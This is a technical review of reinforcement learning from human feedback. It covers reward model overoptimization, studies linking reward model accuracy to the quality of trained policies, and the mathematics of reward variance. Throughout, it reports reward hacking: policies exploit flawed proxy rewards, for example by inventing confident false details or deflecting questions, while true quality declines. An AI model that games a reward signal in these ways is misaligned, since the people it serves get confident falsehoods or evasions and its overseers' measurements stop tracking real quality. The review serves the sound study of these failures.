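Overoptimization still occurred with exact checks. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8k but did worse on other benchmarks. A check can be right about every answer and still measure only part of what makes a response good, such as whether an essay meets its word count but not whether it is useful.

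Later open work has also looked for replacements for PPO. Hugging Face promoted RLOO in 2024 under the title *Putting RL back in RLHF*, and Lambert cites newer methods including DAPO, an open-source system for large-scale reinforcement learning, and group sequence policy optimization, both from 2025. Researchers still use learned reward models with such algorithms, as in Lamparth and colleagues' 2026 experiments with GRPO.

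## Studies that link reward model accuracy to the trained policy

Tulu 2.5 compared only four reward models, too few to measure how a reward model's accuracy relates to the quality of the trained policy. Doing so takes many reward models of different accuracy, a policy trained against each one, and a reliable judge of the results. Human judges are expensive at that scale, so most researchers use another reward model as the judge.

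### A gold reward in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, introduced the design that later studies followed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as chosen. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Because scoring takes little compute, they could track both the proxy and gold scores of the policy's responses throughout training.

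The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to this pattern. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the SFT model, the gain in gold reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(u - v\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(u - v\log d).$$

The constant $u$ reflects how fast the gold reward improves early on, and $v$ reflects how soon overoptimization sets in. Both differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = u/(2v)$ with a value of $u^2/(4v)$, so halving $v$ doubles both the distance the policy can move before the gold reward starts to fall and the most it can gain. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for N up to 60,000.

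The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Under PPO, $u$ was about the same for all of them while $v$ fell steadily with size, so larger reward models helped by delaying overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing and the policy barely improved. Beyond that point, more comparisons always helped. Using four times as much data helped a lot, but making four passes through the same data did not help at all.

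Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs lead to equally good best-of-1,000 responses, whether the low loss comes from a larger model or more data. This is the closest any experiment comes to supporting Meta's claim that improvements in the reward model carry over to the chat model. But the design makes that result more likely. All the proxies came from the GPT-3 family and learned from the same error-free labels, and they ranged from little better than guessing to very good. If the gold reward misjudges what people want, a proxy that copies the mistake also counts as correct.

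The rise and fall has since appeared with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes policies trained on rubric scores, which grade a response against written criteria. In one medical run, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original curves do not specify how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, which matters to anyone buying labels.

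### How selecting on a noisy score selects its errors

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Its mildest form, regressional Goodhart, requires only random error in the measure. A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the top-scoring responses tend to be both good and overrated.

Suppose the quality of responses has a variance of 1, and the reward model's score equals quality plus an independent error that also has a variance of 1. If both follow bell curves, the best of 16 responses will score about 2.5 above average. Only half of that is real, so its quality is about 1.25 above average. A perfect reward model would have found a response 1.77 above average. In general, a response that scores $s$ above average has an expected quality of

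$$s \cdot \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

above average, where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of quality and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the error.

Under these assumptions, accuracy on random pairs depends only on the ratio of the two spreads:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_e}.$$

| Accuracy | Share of a high score that is real | Best-of-N gain, compared with a perfect reward model |
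|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If all errors were like this, accuracy would predict the result very well. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would increase the gain by more than a third. More optimisation would never make responses worse, because a higher score would always mean higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues' gold curves do fall, so their proxies must have made other kinds of error. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that held in the training data no longer holds for the unusual responses that optimisation produces. Such errors may not lower accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs.

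### Ten reward models made by reversing labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) directly measured the link between reward model accuracy and the trained policy's performance. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on a mixture of public datasets, including UltraFeedback, Nectar and HH-RLHF, and reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured each proxy's accuracy as its agreement with the gold reward on responses from RewardBench.

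They then optimised another copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct against each reward model, using best-of-N and PPO without a KL penalty. They scored each proxy by dividing the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising against the gold reward. For example, if the gold reward rises by 2 when the policy trains on it directly and by 1.2 when the policy trains on a proxy, the proxy's ratio is 0.6.

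The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too pessimistic, since accuracy accounts for about 41% of the variation in the PPO results (0.64² ≈ 0.41). But accuracy was an unreliable way to choose the best proxy. Under PPO, choosing the most accurate proxy worked about as well as always getting the second-best of the nine policies.

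Proxies of similar accuracy could also behave very differently. Best-of-N caused almost no overoptimization when the gold reward came from the unaltered labels, but when it came from labels with 15% reversed, the gold reward fell noticeably as N grew for nearly all the proxies.

These results warrant some caution. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they provide far fewer than 90 independent results. In a later comparison of KL penalties, the rank correlation without a penalty was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment for what appears to be the same setup. Reversing labels at random also produces mostly random errors, for which accuracy should work best.

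### Which test pairs predicted best

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on responses from the model that will become the policy. With Llama 3 responses in the test pairs, the rank correlation for PPO was 0.65, slightly above the 0.61 with RewardBench's original responses, but for best-of-N it dropped from 0.75 to 0.64.

The quality of the responses mattered more. The most predictive pairs for best-of-N contained a middling response and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good response and a middling one. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model spends more of the run comparing good responses. An easy test set contains few pairs of good responses.

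Testing reward models on the same subject as the prompts helped predict results only for best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts under best-of-N, but only 0.15 under PPO. This may be because PPO trains the policy on all the prompts together, so training on one subject affects results on the others.

Wen and colleagues also tried five responses per prompt instead of two, which raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67. The benefit disappeared when they held the number of annotator comparisons fixed. Calibration error had almost no correlation with PPO results (0.06), so in this experiment it was a much weaker predictor than accuracy, though good calibration may still make scores easier to interpret.

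### Moderately accurate reward models that gave the best policies

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that reward models of moderate accuracy, rather than the most accurate ones, produced the best policies. They trained three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Their reward models, built on the small text encoder Longformer, judged relevance, factuality or completeness. The researchers varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. The result held for all three qualities and all three sizes of T5.

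| Quality judged | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

The judges were hardly more accurate than the best reward models they were meant to check. A judge that is wrong three times in ten can easily prefer the worse of two similar policies. The most accurate reward model may also fail to produce the best policy by chance. If 20 reward models were equally useful, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only about once in 20 attempts, and the reward model behind the best policy would usually have middling accuracy. Repeated runs with the same reward models would show whether the pattern is real.

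Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted, and that moderately accurate ones gave rewards better suited to each task. Their explanation varies by task, since the best reward model for relevance gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, while the best for factuality gave less variable ones. Longer training changes the size and spread of the scores as well as their accuracy, so accuracy may not have caused the results.

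The study provides limited evidence about open chat models because its training set had 3,853 examples of one narrow task, and accuracy mostly meant classifying text correctly, not choosing between two chat responses. Chen and colleagues call for tests on conversation, larger policies and other reward models. Their result is a good reason to try more than one checkpoint of a reward model, but not to prefer a less accurate one.

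### Human votes on policies trained with DPO

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the PPE benchmark, provides the strongest evidence that reward model accuracy predicts human preference. The researchers had nine reward models score 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they trained a separate copy of Llama with DPO on pairs that matched the top-scoring response to a prompt with one of random rank. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting policies and three unmodified models.

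Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the results better than any other measure, and PPE's correlation with them reached 0.77. This rose to 0.80 when the developers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes.

The differences between policies were small. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena score of 1216, and the worst, trained with Nemotron, had 1172. A gap of 44 points means that the best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, within the margin of error. With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The developers had also compared many measures before identifying the best one.

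Two other features of this experiment favored accuracy as a predictor of the trained policy's quality. Arena visitors supplied both the test labels and the final judgments, so a reward model that matched their preferences would do well on both. DPO also used the reward model only to choose among responses that the original model had already generated. The developers warn that PPO may lead to more overoptimization and require different qualities in a reward model.

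### RewardBench 2 scores, best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a reward model. For best-of-16, they used 113 reward models to select among responses from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on seven benchmarks. The correlation between the average result and the RewardBench 2 score was 0.87. They generated the responses with a fairly weak model because stronger models were right too often for the selection to make much difference. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports a positive relationship for best-of-N in coding and mathematics, using responses from a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model.

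PPO gave different results. Malik and colleagues trained policies from the same SFT model against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. The SFT model scored 54.1, and a DPO model trained on the Tülu preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
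| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Malik and colleagues made some very poor reward models by training on reversed labels, and these produced poor policies. PPO results levelled off above a RewardBench 2 score of about 50. The nine better Tülu reward models differed by 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differed by only 1.2. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which hides any decline late in training and may make the reward models look more alike than they were.

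The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but training a policy against them with PPO barely improved it. Malik and colleagues got the same result with a weaker KL penalty. They conclude that a reward model for PPO should share the policy's lineage, and advise groups to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

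The meaning of "lineage" is less clear here, because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model and differ only in their later training. The PPO code may be part of the cause. The Tulu 2.5 code initialized the value model from the reward model, so if Malik and colleagues did the same, changing the reward model's base also changed the value model used to estimate advantages.

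Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found no such effect when they trained Qwen and Llama policies against reward models from both families using RLOO, which has no value model. Reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, a slight preference similar to the one Malik and colleagues found. But sharing a family made no measurable difference to how much of the gain in score was real. All the reward models learned from the same data, which contained equal shares of responses from three model families, so none had an advantage from familiar text.

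### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Wang and colleagues also compared two reward models with the same accuracy. A Qwen reward model trained on 3,000 pairs and a Llama reward model trained on 20,000 both reached 79.8% on held-out pairs. The researchers then asked the trained policies factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that do not exist |
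|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (SFT model) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (SFT model) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident detail, so the policies trained on it invented more. The Llama reward model gave high scores to responses that looked diligent, and its policies often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Neither reward model could distinguish true answers from false ones. Both had the same reward model accuracy, which did not reveal the difference in what they rewarded, so no developer could have used it to choose between them.

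The two reward models were much closer on a broader measure that Wang and colleagues calculated, the share of the gain in proxy score that the gold reward did not support. For Qwen policies, this share was 41% with the Qwen reward model and 43% with the Llama one. For Llama policies, it was 61% and 66%, respectively. The equally accurate reward models were therefore overoptimized to roughly the same degree, even though the policies behaved in nearly opposite ways. More training data also reduced the unsupported share, which under best-of-64 fell from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

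Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a weaker relationship. They trained four small language models with RLOO against 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4 for every language model and sometimes negative.

They argue that accuracy counts errors that do no harm. Suppose the policy's responses score 1.0 on average, and the reward model gives the better of two responses 0.2 and the worse one 0.6. The order is wrong, but both scores are below average, so training will usually make both responses less likely. Their harm-aware accuracy therefore accepts a pair if

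$$r(x,y_r) < \max\big\{r(x,y_c),\; \bar r(x)\big\},$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt. This measure usually predicted the outcome better, though still not well. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not help consistently.

The same problem affects generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict instead of a single score. *R-Align* (2026) compares two with similar benchmark results, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B but collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, although its reward rose steadily in both runs. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), generative reward models that reason before judging do better on validation tests than those that answer directly, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses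 when they are used to train a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) offers a reason that also applies to ordinary reward models. Some pairs affect the policy's updates more than others, so it matters which pairs a reward model gets wrong as well as how many.

### Why the studies disagree

The correlations vary widely, but they come from experiments that differ in several ways. The correlation for RewardBench 2 and PPO is based on the 17 results that Malik and colleagues published.

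| Study | Reward models | Method | Judge | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Benchmarks | 0.87 |
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* | 9 | DPO | Arena visitors | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Gold reward | 0.75 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Benchmarks | 0.72 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward | 0.64 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Gold reward | Below 0.4 (rank) |

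The choice of algorithm explains part of the pattern. Best-of-N and the DPO experiment used only responses that the original model writes, whereas PPO and RLOO go beyond those responses. Wen and colleagues isolated this effect by using the same reward models and test pairs for both methods, and the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The algorithm can't explain the much lower figure from Shang and colleagues, who also used reinforcement learning. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' main experiment differed only in how many labels were reversed, so accuracy reflected most of the difference between them. More varied reward models can have the same accuracy but quite different biases, as the Qwen and Llama models did.

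The choice of test pairs can even change the sign of the correlation. The PPE paper compared the same nine policies with two benchmarks and found a strong positive correlation for one benchmark and a negative correlation for the other, RewardBench. A finding that accuracy does not predict the policy may therefore often apply only to accuracy on one particular set of pairs.

Different ways of judging a policy measure different kinds of improvement. The benchmarks that Malik and colleagues used mostly test facts, reasoning and code, so a reward model could improve a policy's style without changing the scores much. Arena visitors notice style and may miss a wrong fact. If a gold reward shares a bias with the proxies, a policy that exploits the bias will appear to improve. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging two gold rewards from different model families and checking them against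 separate language model judges, which agreed with them on about 86% of pairs. Shang and colleagues saw similar trends with a second gold reward and with a GPT judge, so errors in ArmoRM probably don't explain the low correlations they found.

The range of accuracies may matter most. Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment included 12 reward models that were built on Tülu and used matching prompts. Across all 12, the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance is 0.88, but without the three deliberately poor models it is −0.26. Gao and colleagues included proxies barely better than guessing, which helps explain why their curves are so orderly. A group choosing among several competent reward models is working in the narrower range, where accuracy on a general benchmark does little to predict which will train the best policy.

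That range does not begin at a fixed score. One of Malik and colleagues' poor reward models scored 67.9% on the original RewardBench, and the policy trained with it scored about four points lower than those trained with the better reward models. In Tulu 2.5, a policy trained with a reward model that scored even lower was about as good as the others.

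## Mathematical analysis of why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Reward models of similar accuracy can train policies of very different quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

### Reward variance

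Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy writes to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two responses it generates independently. The variance is therefore half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses. Responses that the policy almost never generates hardly affect the variance.

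If every gap between rewards shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the reward model's accuracy stays the same but the variance of its rewards falls by a factor of a million. Random label noise has a similar but milder effect.

### Two reward models and three responses

Suppose a policy writes responses 1 and 2 about half the time each, and response 3, the best of the three, about once in a million attempts.

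| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0625 |
| Reward model A | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0001 |
| Reward model B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable weight. Without a KL penalty, training changes that weight at the rate

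$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

Under A the average score is 0.01, so the push on response 2 is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Under B the average is 0.5 and the push is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 50 times stronger. Solving the equations for the whole run shows that the policy takes about 6.6 units of training time to reach 90% probability of writing response 2 under B, and about 330 under A. After 6.6 units, the average gold reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.45 under B but only to 0.26 under A. Training on B is also twice as fast as training on the gold reward itself, because B exaggerates the gap between the two common responses.

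B's mistake matters later in training, because response 3 starts with exactly the average score and becomes rarer as soon as the average rises. With B, the policy ends up always writing response 2, which has a gold reward of 0.5. A's scores favour response 3, which has a gold reward of 1, but the push training gives a response is proportional to its probability, so the policy would need more than a million units of time to learn to write response 3. In a run that samples 10,000 responses, response 3 has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once.

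Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. If response 3 is among the candidates, A selects it however small its other gaps are. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

### Why low variance means slow training

Theorem 1 generalizes the example to any language model that writes one token at a time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. The theorem gives a minimum for this time:

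$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient β, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. The minimum applies to gains in the gold reward as well as in the score used for training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum tenfold.

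The proof starts from the fact that adding a constant to every score has no effect on the gradient, the direction and size of the push on the weights. Only deviations from the average count. Razin and colleagues split the responses into those whose scores lie within a distance $c$ of the average and those further away. The first group contributes at most an amount proportional to $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the second group has a total probability of at most $V/c^2$, where $V$ is the variance, so its contribution is limited too. The gradient is then at most proportional to

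$$c+\frac{V}{c^2},$$

and choosing $c=V^{1/3}$ makes both terms the same size, which gives the cube root.

A small initial gradient would not matter if it grew quickly, so the rest of the proof limits its growth. It shows that the variance grows at a rate of at most a constant times $V^{4/3}$, and the variance therefore stays close to its starting value for a time of order $V^{-1/3}$.

The theorem gives a minimum time but no maximum, so high variance does not guarantee fast training. The minimum can also be far below the actual time. In the example, A's variance is 2,500 times smaller than B's, but the cube root of 2,500 is only about 14. For tabular policies, which have a separate weight for each response, the proofs use a stricter minimum based on the square root, which is 50 here and matches the example.

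### Perfect accuracy without progress

Theorem 2 shows that, for any starting tabular policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain in gold reward. There is also a very inaccurate reward model with which training takes time of order $1/\pi(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is some response good enough to supply the gain. With 1,000 possible responses, the inaccurate model may rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly.

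Razin and colleagues' slow reward model ranks responses correctly but gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, so Theorem 1's argument applies. The fast reward model scores $y^*$ far above all other responses and ranks the others in reverse order. These ranking errors do little harm because training moves the policy straight to $y^*$. But if the policy rarely writes $y^*$, training is slow even with this reward model.

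This proves that such reward models exist, but not that they are common. The full version covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so an accurate reward model can also be the faster one.

The best reward model also depends on the policy (Theorem 3). Suppose one reward model gives a high score to one good response, a second gives a high score to a different good response, and each gives the same low score to everything else. A policy that often writes the first response but almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model but slowly from the second, which gives it nearly constant scores. The reverse holds for a policy that often writes the second but almost never the first. In the earlier example, if the policy wrote all three responses equally often, A would have higher variance than B (0.22 versus 0.17) as well as higher accuracy.

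This could explain why Malik and colleagues found that reward models from a different lineage were excellent at best-of-16 but poor in PPO. Such models might rank the policy's responses correctly but score them close together. Testing this explanation would require their scores on the policy's responses.

### Six reward models for one policy

For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on AlpacaFarm data and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. They relabelled about 33,000 UltraFeedback pairs with ArmoRM and kept another 8,284 prompts for reinforcement learning. They then trained five reward models, each with a different share of the UltraFeedback pairs replaced by pairs of the policy's own responses.

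They made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept every ranking correct. To put all the scores on one scale, they divided each reward model's scores by the standard deviation of those scores over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
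| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy three times against each reward model, using RLOO with two responses per prompt and β = 0.05. The shrunken gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During roughly the first pass through the prompts, training on a learned reward model also raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The gap was larger for a 1B policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes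 fell. With accurate reward models, the policy also usually reached a given gold reward while moving less far from the SFT model.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a 1B policy under several conditions. The table shows how strongly each property of the reward models correlated with gains early in training.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training score | Variance and gain in gold reward | Accuracy on the policy's responses and gain in gold reward | Variance averaged with accuracy and gain in gold reward |
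|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, different score scaling | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The correlation of 0.83 is the highest of five, and with only six reward models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. The combined measure in the last column averages variance with accuracy on both the policy's responses and UltraFeedback's. It did better, which makes sense because a policy needs a strong training signal that also moves it in the right direction.

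The correlations with the training score are very high partly because each reward model has its own scale. If two policies improve equally relative to the usual spread of their scores, the one whose reward model has the wider spread will show the larger gain in training score. Gains in gold reward don't have this problem because they are all measured on one scale.

The design also makes it hard to separate the effects of variance and accuracy. The five trained reward models in the main experiment rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses. Only the shrunken gold reward, which the researchers built for the purpose, departs from this order. The experiment shows that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it limits ordinary reward models.

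Of the five reward models, the one trained on none of the policy's responses was the most accurate on the public UltraFeedback dataset and the least accurate on the policy's responses, so a group that tested only on UltraFeedback would have chosen it.

### Public reward models and six policies

A second experiment used four public reward models. One of them, an 8B model from the Tulu project, was the largest model in the study. The policies had at most about 3B parameters. The table shows the average gain in gold reward, with RewardBench scores in the header.

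| Policy | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
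| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model differed among the three smaller policies, as Theorem 3 allows, but GRM-Llama was best for all three larger ones. Several of the differences are within the variation between runs. When the researchers replaced RLOO with GRPO, the Tulu reward model went from first to last for the fine-tuned Llama 1B policy, with a gain of 0.274.

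RM-Gemma-2B shows that high variance alone doesn't make a good reward model. It had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it gave the smallest gain in gold reward for four of the six policies. Its accuracy on the policies' responses was 64% to 68%, compared with 70% to 76% for the others. Razin and colleagues' results don't support the claim that variance matters more than accuracy, although *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), which extends the idea to methods such as DPO, credits them with establishing it.

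### From the theorems to a PPO run

None of these experiments used PPO. Razin and colleagues chose RLOO because it needs less compute. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does use PPO, with a 1B Llama policy and UltraRM-13b as the gold reward. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and two variants performed about equally in best-of-N, but under PPO the two variants soon made the policy worse. This decline came from overoptimization, which is a different problem from slow learning.

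The theorems also assume exact gradients, which average over every possible response. A real run estimates the gradient from a few samples, so a small gradient can be lost in the noise. Theorems 2 and 3 further assume a tabular policy, in which training on one response doesn't teach the policy anything about similar ones. In a real network, making response 2 more likely could also raise the probability of a better response that resembles it.

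The advantage of an inaccurate, high-variance reward model is also limited to early training, because its errors eventually outweigh it. Chat models usually get only a few passes through their prompts, so this early phase matters in practice. A group that can train for longer has more reason to prefer an accurate reward model.

### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 raises the variance. In the example, multiplying A's scores by 50 makes its push on response 2 as strong as B's. However, Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change the trends, and they warn that it amplifies noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal.

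Their use of Adam is another reason to think the overall scale of the scores probably wasn't what slowed training. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the scores by a constant largely cancels out, except that it changes the relative strength of the KL penalty.

The share of score variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt may have mattered instead. The researchers normalized each reward model's scores to a total variance of about one across all prompts, so the reward variance they report is roughly this share. For the gold reward, it was only about a quarter. The rest came from some prompts getting higher scores than others, which does not help a policy choose between responses. The researchers shrank the gold scores on only half the prompts because normalization would have undone a uniform change.

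RLOO compares responses to the same prompt, which removes differences in average reward between prompts. PPO's value model has to predict these differences, and any error adds noise to the advantages. A reward model that gives similar scores to responses to the same prompt may therefore cause more problems in PPO than in these experiments. Normalizing PPO's advantages over a whole batch corrects their overall size but does not give more weight to prompts with small reward gaps.

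### Dividing by each prompt's spread

GRPO adjusts for each prompt separately by subtracting the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that without this division, GRPO is equivalent to RLOO, up to a constant that the learning rate can absorb.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, the division removes all information about the size of the score gap. Scores of 0 and 0.02 give the same pair of advantages as scores of 0 and 1, so reward models A and B would push the policy equally hard towards response 2. Razin and colleagues also sampled two responses per prompt in their GRPO runs. If they used the standard division, score gaps could have affected those runs only through the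 KL penalty, which would make the runs a poor test of the variance theory.

Normalization removes one problem but can create another by making the reward model's accuracy on close pairs matter more. Suppose the model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true gap between two responses is 1, the model will almost always rank them correctly. If the gap is 0.02, it will be right only about 56% of the time, yet GRPO gives both pairs equal weight. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument for GRPO, in which the minimum error of the estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

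Experiments suggest that the effect depends on how reliable the reward is. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and error-free. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes a more serious failure in image generation, where common reward models score different pictures for one prompt almost identically. Normalization led the policy to optimize for these tiny differences while real image quality declined.

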